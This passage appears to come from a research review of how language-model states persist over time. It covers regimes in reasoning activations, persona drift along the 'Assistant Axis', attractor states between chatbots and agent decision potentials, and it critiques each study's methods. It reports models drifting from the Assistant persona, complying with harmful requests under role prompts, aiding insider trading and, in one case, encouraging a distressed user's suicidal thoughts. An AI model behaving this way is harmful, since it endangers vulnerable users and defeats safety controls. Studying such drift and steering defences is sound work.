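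Switching models are much older than this study, and *Generating Narrative Text in a Switching Dynamical System* (2020) had already applied one to stories, also with one step per sentence. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2016), Linderman, Blei and colleagues point out that the standard form does not learn the conditions under which each regime occurs. In the switching model that Harrasse and colleagues use, the chance of a switch depends only on the current regime, not on the text the language model has just written.

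### Base and reasoning-tuned models

Each cell below gives the base model's average first and the reasoning-tuned model's second. The relaxation times are converted from the average spectral gaps.

| Model pair | Regimes in use | Chance of staying | Differentiation of transitions | Spectral gap | Relaxation time (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 | 4.5, 9.5 |
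| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.07 | 3.6, 13.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.12 | 5.4, 7.8 |
| Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.11 | 6.6, 8.6 |

The average stay in a regime grows from 3.3 to 5.6 sentences in Llama-8B, but persistence does not rise in Qwen-14B. The average spectral gap falls in all four pairs, though for Qwen-14B it rises slightly on two of the benchmarks. Only the differentiation of transitions increases for every pair on every benchmark. The study reports only one relaxation time per model, so we cannot tell whether a clear gap separates the slowest process from the next one, as the separation test requires.

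Differentiation measures how far the transition probabilities are from a random choice among all K regimes. It equals the chance of staying minus 1/K, as long as no switch to another regime has a probability above 1/K. With K set to the number of regimes in use, this formula comes within 0.02 of the reported value for all eight models. For Qwen-14B it gives 0.78 − 1/3.0 = 0.45 and 0.77 − 1/5.8 = 0.60. The rise between these two values therefore comes from the larger number of regimes, and the study's most consistent result adds little to the two columns before it.

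The number of regimes, K, also affects how persistent each regime appears. Harrasse and colleagues prove that when K is too large, a fit can split one regime into interchangeable copies and still describe the data equally well. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of continuing from one sentence to the next. If we split it into two copies and pick one at random for each sentence, each copy has only a 45% chance of continuing.

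This makes it hard to compare models that have different numbers of regimes. With K fixed at 5, persistence rose in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks, and the average for Qwen-14B went from 0.66 to 0.81. But the usual fit had found only about three regimes in the base version of Qwen-14B, so fitting five may have split some of them and artificially lowered that version's persistence. The comparison is cleanest for Llama-8B, because both versions have about 4.6 regimes.

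Length is another possible explanation. Reasoning-tuned models usually write more, and BIC tends to favour more regimes when there is more data, because the improvement in fit grows with N while the penalty grows only with ln N. Harrasse and colleagues report no control for length.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show that correcting for length can reverse a result. They measured the directness of a chain of reasoning, which is the straight-line distance between its first and last activations divided by the length of the path between them. For a random walk, taking four times as many steps roughly halves the directness. Harder problems in coding, mathematics and logic had less direct paths, but the models also wrote more about them. After a correction for length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three subjects.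 Reasoning-trained models differed clearly from the others only in coding, where the median corrected correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.41, compared with −0.04 for the baselines.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also describes a pattern of changing activations that is strongest in reasoning models and weaker on questions that mainly require knowledge. The paper does not isolate a single cause of this pattern.

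### Why training might lengthen or shorten a regime

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning favours persistence because rewarding the final answer encourages the model to stay with a coherent strategy. However, three of their four reasoning-tuned models were trained to imitate reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so the reward could have affected them only through that text. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B on 100,000 such examples, the number of regimes in use rose and the spectral gap fell, with the largest changes around the middle of training, but persistence decreased. They suggest that longer training or full fine-tuning might be needed to restore it.

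*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a Markov chain in which rare hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, connect clusters of easy steps, such as routine algebra. The expected time to reach the answer is proportional to 1/ε, where ε sets the probability of the hard steps. Reinforcement learning helps by raising ε, so the theory predicts that successful training should reduce the time a model spends in each cluster. These clusters need not correspond to the regimes that Harrasse and colleagues found, so both accounts could be right, but it isn't obvious that a better reasoner should stay in each regime for longer.

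### How much persistence the method creates

The encoder learns to keep neighbouring sentences close together, so it could create persistence by itself, as a running average does. To check, Harrasse and colleagues retrained it to bring together random non-neighbouring sentences from the same answer. With K fixed at 5, the reasoning-tuned models still had higher persistence in all 12 comparisons, though the difference for Qwen-14B on MATH-500 was only 0.01.

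This control is also biased, because it pulls together all the sentences about one problem. As a result, z may come to encode the problem, which never changes within an answer. The researchers also replaced the encoder with principal component analysis, which uses no such pairs. They still found a qualitative difference between base and reasoning-tuned models, but the regimes were markedly less persistent. The difference between the two kinds of model is therefore more trustworthy than the relaxation times.

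Accuracy does not fully explain the difference either. On GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the base model stayed in one regime for an average of 2.86 sentences and the reasoning-tuned model for 8.65, again with K fixed at 5.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the values of z within each answer before fitting the switching model. The average run on GSM8K fell from 7.98 to 3.04 sentences in reasoning-tuned Qwen-14B, and from 7.82 to 3.05 in reasoning-tuned Llama-8B. The regimes therefore depend partly on the order of the sentences. But the shuffled runs are still much longer than the 1.25 sentences that a random order would give on average if every answer used five regimes equally. Individual answers probably use some regimes much more than others, perhaps because the regimes partly reflect the subject of the problem.

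The regimes also add little to prediction. R² is the share of the variation in the next z that a model predicts. With the sentences in their true order, the switching model raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule on GSM8K and MATH-500. In all six comparisons, the improvement was larger for the base model than for its reasoning-tuned version. We would expect the opposite if reasoning training made the regimes govern the activations more strongly.

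To test closure, Harrasse and colleagues ran the Chapman-Kolmogorov check on the sequences of regimes. Sequences from reasoning-tuned models satisfied it more closely than shuffled sequences did, while the results for base models were more scattered. This is weak support for closure, because shuffled sequences are like coin flips and should also pass, apart from sampling error. The fitting procedure also labels the sentences on the assumption that each regime depends only on the previous one.

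In the state-swap test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong regimes. Predictions became substantially worse for every model and benchmark, especially in later layers. This shows that the fitted model's rules differ from one another. The test cannot show that the network uses the regimes, because the researchers did not change any of the network's activations. Any method that sorts sentences into groups and fits a separate rule to each would probably get a similar result.

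### Transplanting the dynamics into a base model

Harrasse and colleagues did intervene on the network in another experiment. After every 20 tokens written by a base model, they used the encoder from its reasoning-tuned version to find the nearest regime. They then looked up the most likely next regime and pushed the activations in the direction that its rule predicted. They tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its attempts, and again allowed eight attempts:

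| Base model | Benchmark | Problems | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

The comparison score is zero because of how the researchers chose the problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at each attempt. It has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, but even then it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without help. The study reports no second set of unsteered attempts and no random pushes of the same size, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the transplanted dynamics.

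It is also unclear what the researchers transplanted. A regime with more than a 50% chance of continuing is its own most likely successor, so the procedure must usually have pushed the model to stay in its current regime. If the improvement survives a fair comparison, it would be evidence that persistence itself helps, but the researchers would need to test pushes towards staying separately from pushes towards switching.

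The regimes may still be useful for choosing between attempts. The researchers gave each regime a value based on how often it occurred in correct and incorrect answers. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four answers, stops each after a quarter of the token budget and continues only the most promising one. It then generates some new answers and selects a final one. PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, the standard method, which samples several answers and takes the most common, in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen-14B, it scored 2.1 points lower.

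Each setting had only 18 to 50 problems, all of which the base model had repeatedly failed. The score for an unfinished answer also combines the encoder's measure of quality, the value and likelihood of the transitions, and a penalty for time spent in regimes associated with failure. The result shows that activations early in an answer carry some information about whether it will succeed, but not that the persistence of regimes is the part that matters.

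### Regimes or stages of a solution

A regime might simply be a stage in solving a problem. Planning, calculating and checking each take several sentences, so any label for the current stage would change slowly.

Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with its stage of reasoning. In reasoning-tuned Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. In each of the three models, one regime consisted mostly of final answers, while planning was spread more widely across regimes. They take this as evidence that the regimes have distinct functions, but the results fit the simpler explanation equally well.

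Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found strong signs of stages without using a switching model. They recorded the activations of Llama-8B just before each numbered step of a solution and trained classifiers to identify the step. Classifiers trained on one version of the model (base, instruction-tuned or reasoning-tuned) usually reached over 90% accuracy on the other versions too. The base model's activations therefore already encode its progress through a solution, and reasoning training mainly makes the approach of the final answer detectable at earlier layers. Similarly, when Harrasse and colleagues applied a base model's fitted rules to its reasoning-tuned version, the rules lost only about a quarter of their predictive fit.

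Sun and colleagues also changed the activations directly. Pushing them towards the region that precedes final answers shortened the reasoning, and pushing them away from it lengthened the reasoning. Progress through a solution is therefore a better candidate for a variable that controls behaviour than a regime whose evidence of an effect comes from the state-swap test. However, progress is not a disposition, because it starts again with each problem, as the Sokoban agent's plan does.

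To separate regimes from stages, researchers could take sentences at the same stage and check whether the regime still helps predict what comes next. They would also have to allow for the model working out its stage from the text it has already written. Some experimental models avoid this complication by reasoning in activations alone, with each step feeding into the next. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, in very small models. The steps tended to get smaller with CODI, while COCONUT showed a burst of expansion partway through. Each model took only six steps, too few to measure a long relaxation time.

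### Beliefs that last through a chain of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, had earlier fitted a switching model to activations at the ends of sentences, using eight older language models. They used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to 40 numbers, which kept about half of the variance, and found four regimes. Their model predicted the next activations with an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. The improvement was larger than Harrasse and colleagues found, but the two studies used different layers and measurements. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded small changes between sentences before fitting, and their chains averaged about four transitions, far too few to establish a relaxation time of ten sentences.

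In one experiment, they used longer chains, of about 50 sentences, to study something closer to a disposition. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. At each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score between 0 and 1. The scores tended either to stay near 0 or to rise sharply towards 1. A switching model with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

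Unlike a stage of a solution, a belief can last until the end and affect many later statements. But the misinformation may have remained in the context and kept producing the belief. To rule this out, the researchers would have to delete the misinformation, and any sentences in which the model had repeated it, after the score had risen.

### Chaos in reasoning traces

A slow variable can exist even when the exact wording is unpredictable. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how sensitive a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters is to very small random changes in the numbers that represent the prompt. The model always chose the most probable token, so nothing else was random.

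In a classic chaotic system, a small difference d between two runs grows exponentially at first:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt), with λ greater than 0

In the language model, by contrast, about 90% of pairs of runs began with identical text, and the difference between their activations sometimes even shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved apart. An exponential curve generally fitted this jump badly, so the researchers could not get a robust value for the Lyapunov exponent, λ. The model is clearly sensitive to small disturbances, but the evidence for chaos in the strict mathematical sense is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

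Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed together because identical new text filled the window before the disturbance could change a token. With long windows, they separated after a delay. The disturbance's lasting influence therefore depended on access to the original prompt, as we would expect if that influence were stored in the context, including its cached activations.

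Their recordings also provide some independent support for regimes. The activations often stayed in one region for a while and then moved abruptly to another. No encoder had been trained to keep neighbouring sentences together, so the method is less likely to have created this pattern. But the jumps frequently coincided with a change of topic, so the pattern may reflect the text's subject.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single activation vector cannot adequately describe the model's state, because what happens next depends on a window of earlier activations. This counts against closure for a switching model that predicts the next sentence from the current z and regime alone. Their experiment could also provide a stronger test of the regimes by comparing when pairs of runs pass through each regime after their wording diverges, though they did not make this comparison. If the runs still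 passed through the same regimes at similar times, the regimes would describe something more stable than the text.

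## Persona and settling points in long conversations

A persona could last through a whole conversation and affect replies on any subject, so it resembles a disposition more than a stage of reasoning does. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a chatbot's departure from its default persona, the Assistant. The natural unit of time is the conversation turn. If persona is a slow variable, a model that has drifted should take several turns to return, even when the next messages are ordinary.

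### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer fully or partly expressed the role, and the researchers discarded answers that did neither. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play. This produced 377 to 463 averages, or role vectors, per model.

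Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors. That is few for layers with thousands of activations, but averaging over many answers had already removed most of the other variation. The persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat replies.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other, close to the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an axis directly:

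v = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the full role-play vectors

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto v. The method extends earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for single traits that also help predict the effects of fine-tuning. The calculation ignores the order of events, so position along the axis might change quickly or slowly over a conversation.

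The axis affects behaviour. Prompts that assigned the models a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the harmful questions. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer. Steering away from it made the models more likely to invent a name and a life story, and strong steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

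Lu and colleagues also tried capping, which changes an activation vector h only when its position falls below a chosen minimum c:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − c, 0)

Here v has length 1. If c is 5 and the position is 3, capping adds 2v, and if the position is 7, it does nothing. The researchers set c close to the Assistant's usual position and capped 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. This is better evidence of control than ordinary steering, because capping only moves the position to a value that often occurs naturally. But the researchers capped every token, so the experiment does not show whether a persona would stay at its new position after capping stopped.

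### How much the latest message explains

To track persona over time, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant persona when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Llama gradually drifted away as a simulated user became more distressed, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. It did not do this when the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping.

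A gradual fall like this could come from a slow variable or from the user's messages, which were changing too. Lu and colleagues therefore turned 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used these to predict the position of the model's next reply, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. When they instead predicted the change from the previous reply's position, R² was 0.10. They conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on the previous position.

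If so, the position is a driven variable. A slow variable can give the opposite pattern. Suppose that a slow variable z moves a tenth of the way at each turn towards a value m set by the latest message, and that successive messages are unrelated. Then m explains only 19% of the variance in z, but 95% of the variance in how much z changes from one turn to the next.

In a real conversation, however, successive messages are related, and then the two regressions cannot tell the cases apart:

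| | Driven variable | Slow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | z = m | New z = 0.9 × old z + 0.1 × m |
| Relaxation time | Less than one turn | 9.5 turns |
| Correlation between successive values of m | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Random noise, as a share of the measured variance | 30% | 0.6% |
| R² for the position | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R² for the change | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A correlation as high as 0.95 is plausible. The data combine coding, writing, therapy and philosophy, and a conversation usually stays on one of them, so part of the high R² may come from distinguishing coding messages from emotional ones. The user's messages also depend on the model's earlier replies, as Lu and colleagues point out. If the model drifts and the user responds in kind, the next message carries information about the earlier position. A more direct check would be to add the previous position to the regression and see whether the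 prediction improves.

In another experiment, the position did predict behaviour one turn later. Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role prompt was still in the context and could have affected both replies. The position also doesn't fully describe the persona. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

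### The same question after different histories

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) held the latest message fixed and varied the history. People donated 57 long working sessions with coding agents, each with between 28 and 2,484 user turns. At various points in a session, the researchers copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They asked it again after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the copied context.

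Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that says the model has no personal preferences scores high, while one that simply picks Python scores 0. The measure of drift is

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The main comparison covered 23 models on five coding-related questions, mostly at 12 points in one session. In 17 of the models, the gap was at least 0.30. These are some of the results:

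| Model | Drift gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor whether it had reasoning training predicted the gap. Newer models tested in September 2026 varied just as much, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The size of the gap depends on the judge. Five judges gave Claude Sonnet 5 average gaps from −0.12 to 0.17 across all 57 sessions, though they agreed more on which models drifted most. Most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so they may have partly imitated its style.

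The history therefore matters even when the latest message is the same, which rules out the simplest version of the driven-variable account, at least for this behaviour. But the drift does not build up. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Over whole sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly.

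The details of the history hardly mattered either. On Sonnet 5, a shuffled or unrelated session changed the answers about as much as the real session did. Ding and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from real coding text in general. This fits a weak form of closure, in which thousands of tokens affect the answer mainly through a coarse summary, such as "this is a coding session". However, the average gap on Sonnet 5 was only about 0.17, so a test on a model that drifts more would be more convincing.

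Coding agents sometimes replace most of their context with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction could show whether drift outlasts the text that caused it. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only 0.03. In the main session, though, the researchers took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Drift appeared within 25 steps in three of the four Claude models they tested for this, so new coding text could have restored any lost drift by then.

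A short reminder removed the drift. It stated that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a terse reply. On Sonnet 4.5, scores rose to the maximum and stayed there for at least 20 turns. On Sonnet 5, they were still close to the maximum 100 messages later. If the drifted persona were an attractor, we would expect the reminder's effect to fade as the model returned to that persona. But the reminder stayed in the context and almost specified the answers to the test questions, so the effect could have lasted because the model was just following instructions.

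Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis. This moved the model's position back towards the Assistant, but the scores fell slightly instead of recovering, so the axis failed the control test for this behaviour. The result is not decisive, because they steered at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues found that capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. Another possibility is that the axis controls compliance with harmful requests but not willingness to name a favourite language.

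### Where conversations between models end up

When two language models talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the other's input, and no human brings the conversation back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style and approach. When two copies of the same model debated, all models' replies started out similar, then moved towards regions of the embedding space specific to each model. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended in comparable regions.

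The regions are less clearly separated than they appear from the main score. This score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance includes the spread of both sets, so the score cannot be below 1, and two models with the same distribution of final replies would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are stronger evidence of separation.

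Different models also affected each other unequally. Let s_A and s_B be the points where models A and B end up when each debates a copy of itself, and m the point where A ends up with B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

If α is 0, A has not moved towards B, and if it is 1, A has moved the whole way along the line between them. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 0.27. Random variation may account for part of these values. The ending s_A is somewhat random, and m − s_A and s_B − s_A share its random error because both subtract it. With hundreds of dimensions, this shared error makes α positive on average even if B has no influence.

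Pairings with Claude Haiku give more direct evidence that models influence each other. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when paired with it. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the conversation history so that each model saw which lines were its own, and found that personas drifted less and the models stopped mirroring each other. At least some of the influence between models may therefore come from confusion about who wrote what.

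The best-known settling point comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model describes 200 conversations between copies of it, each 30 turns long and with no set task. The conversations tended to move from questions about consciousness to expressions of gratitude and spiritual language, and finally to very short messages full of emoji. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to do this.

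The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in them. In one example, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the conversation moved from criminal logistics to Buddhist phrases. We would expect conversations with such different starting points to reach the same state if it were an attractor with a wide basin (the set of starting points that lead to it).

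Later models tend to settle into different states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of more recent Anthropic tests with the same design, reports that 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in the bliss state, which disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. In Sonnet 4.6, 66% of conversations shrank to single emoji. In Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. The weights evidently determine which settling points exist, and the growing transcript brings the conversation to one of them.

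### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

A much simpler loop shows settling more precisely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The text soon alternated between two versions. For example, a senator's filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one round, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

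The researchers measured this with

score = 1 − average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier

The edit distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. For English sentences, the scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary paraphrase is about 0.68 away from its source, equivalent to a score of 0.32. Over successive rounds, the model predicted its next paraphrase with increasing confidence and reconstructed the previous one more easily. Polishing a text or translating it back and forth produced similar cycles.

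Wang and colleagues tried to break the cycle by switching randomly between prompts, alternating between four different models, and making sampling more random, but it persisted. Models from different developers can share a cycle, so it cannot depend on any one model's weights. When the researchers also gave the model the previous paraphrase and asked for a text that differed from both inputs, the cycle had three steps instead of two. The model's weights had not changed, so the length of the cycle depends on how much history the model receives at each step.

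Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when words were replaced with synonyms, to 0.66 when words were inserted or deleted, and to 0.62 when words were swapped. The alternation clearly persists despite these edits, but the score can't show whether the text returned to its original pair of versions, because it only compares texts two rounds apart. A text that slowly moved from one pair of versions to another would still score well. Testing for a return would require editing the text once and comparing later rounds with an unedited run.

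### Return after a disturbance

Most of these studies show only where a conversation settles, not whether it returns there after a disturbance. Lu and colleagues describe one apparent return. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position moved far from the Assistant. Requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought it back. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with earlier unethical requests.

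Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But the position came back in response to questions of a kind that keep a model near the Assistant in any conversation, and it fell again when the user asked about the broker's background. A variable driven by the user's messages would behave the same way. Recovery during neutral messages would be stronger evidence of an attractor.

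Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, directly tested the effect of a disturbance, though on kinds of text instead of personas. GPT-4o mini repeatedly continued its own output for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted a passage partway through. The passages resembled natural continuations so that the model would find them hard to ignore. Kaplanski sorted the texts into clusters by similarity and checked whether each loop returned to its original cluster.

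Two undisturbed loops with the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time by chance alone. A loop disturbed by a 400-token passage ended in a different cluster from its undisturbed twin about 67% of the time, so the passage accounted for only about half of the disagreement.

Loops were more likely to return to their original cluster when the model saw less of their history. When it saw only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage permanently moved 36% of loops out of their original cluster. When it saw the whole history, a passage of that length moved about 50%, and 1,500-token passages moved 75% to 80%. Kaplanski explains that with the shorter memory, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of view before the end. The displacement therefore seems to last mainly while the text that caused it remains in the context.

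The variety of the inserted text mattered as well as the amount. With the full history, long passages that repeated the same text pushed 54% to 58% of loops out for good, compared with 74% to 79% for passages with varied content.

Kaplanski also ran loops in which the model received only its previous output. In one version, the model received the inserted passage for a single step, and the loop kept only what it wrote in response. Only 12% to 32% of these loops ended in a different cluster from the matching undisturbed loops. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to a brief disturbance followed by recovery, but the passage may barely have changed the model's output in the first place.

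The same design would work for personas. Researchers could steer a model away from the Assistant persona for one turn, leave that reply in the transcript, and continue with neutral messages. If the model returned to the Assistant persona over several turns, that persona would behave like an attractor. If it returned at once, its persona would be a driven variable. If it kept moving away, the transcript would be reinforcing the drift.

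## Objectives over long tasks and repeated decisions

While a persona affects how a model replies, an objective would affect which outcomes an agent works towards, possibly over hundreds of actions. If an objective governs an agent, a few facts about the outcomes it favours should explain many of its decisions. Some researchers have looked for such facts in the pattern of an agent's moves, and others have put agents under pressure to see how long they keep to a goal.

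### A potential over task states

Developers often train agents with a reward for good results and a penalty for departing too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, worked out what ideal training of this kind does to an agent that moves among a fixed set of task states, such as the checkpoints of a calculation. Let Qᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state i to state j before training, and Rᵢⱼ the reward for that move. After training, the probability is

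Tᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ e^(Rᵢⱼ/β) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities of all moves from state i add up to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. The smaller β is, the more the agent concentrates on the best-rewarded moves.

Suppose the reward depends only on where the agent arrives, and call the reward for arriving at state j uⱼ. Each state then has a potential,

Φᵢ = −uᵢ − β ln(Σₖ Qᵢₖ e^(uₖ/β))

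and the agent tends to move from high potential to low. The first term makes well-rewarded states low. The second reflects the rewards available at the next move.

For example, take three states with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for arriving. Before training, the agent was equally likely to move to either of the other two states, and β is 1. From state 1 it chooses between states 2 and 3, and from state 2 it chooses between states 1 and 3, so

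T₁₂ = e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.269

T₂₁ = e⁰/(e⁰ + e²) = 0.119

The natural logarithm of T₁₂/T₂₁ is 0.81. The potentials of the three states are −1.62, −2.43 and −2.62, and the first two also differ by 0.81. The log ratios for the other two pairs also match their differences in potential, which are 0.19 and 1.00.

Some agents have no potential. For example, an agent might tend to go round in a circle, from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, choosing each of these moves with probability 0.73. The log ratio is 1 for every move, so the total round the circle is 3. Potential differences round a closed loop always add up to 0, so no potential can describe this agent.

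Song and Zhu's order parameter r measures how well a potential describes a model:

r = correlation between φᵢ − φⱼ and ln(Tᵢⱼ/Tⱼᵢ), over pairs of states

Here φ is a potential estimated only from the observed moves, without reward information. In the three-state example, r is 1. Each version of a model has a single r, which can change between training rounds but not while the agent is working.

Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on each of two tasks. In one, the model chose which of 8 safety tests to run next. In the other, it chose which of 12 checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem to visit next. The prompts did not show the rewards. In every round, they placed the model in each state 4,096 times and counted its choices. Training fell short of the ideal, so they also estimated an effective β, which was about three times the nominal value.

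| Correlation between | 8 states | 12 states |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and measured changes in the transition probabilities | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Potential estimated from moves and potential predicted from rewards | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The order parameter r rose during training on both tasks and reached 0.78 on the safety tests. When Song and Zhu repeated that task with a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, r rose from 0.10 to 0.51, with wide error bars. This replication is weak evidence because eight states form only 28 pairs. Even if the 28 log ratios were unrelated random numbers, the best-fitting potential would typically reach an r of about 0.5. Song and Zhu's estimate does not maximise r, so its chance level should be lower. The comparison with the predicted potential is more convincing because the estimate did not use the rewards.

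In another experiment, the reward also depended on which state the agent came from. Training still increased the average reward, but the final r fell from 0.78 to 0.46 as this part of the reward grew. An agent can therefore get better at its task without acquiring much of a potential. The effect of training was also narrow, since training on the safety tests hardly changed the model's choices in the heat-conduction problem.

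An earlier study, *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models may have potentials even without training on the task. The researchers looked for detailed balance, a property of systems at equilibrium in which every move is as frequent as its reverse. They gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. Across 140 loops of three words, the log ratios of forward to reverse frequencies summed to roughly zero, as detailed balance requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline", the two words with the lowest potential.

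A second agent, which searched for formulas to fit data, made 50,228 moves, and r was 0.92. But the researchers had fitted potentials for 7,484 states to 21,697 different transitions, or about three transitions per state, so some of this agreement comes from the flexibility of the fit. They also looked for a formula that calculates the potential from the features of a state. The best one had only 49 parameters, and 70% of the agent's most probable moves lowered the potential it calculated, while 26% raised it.

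The weights and the prompt fix the potential, so it is not a slow variable while the agent is working. Only the agent's position changes. Song and Zhu also chose the states and the simple rewards in advance. Their prompt told the model its current state but not how it had got there, so the experiment could not show whether an agent's history affects what it does next, which matters a great deal in a long task.

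### Goal drift in long runs

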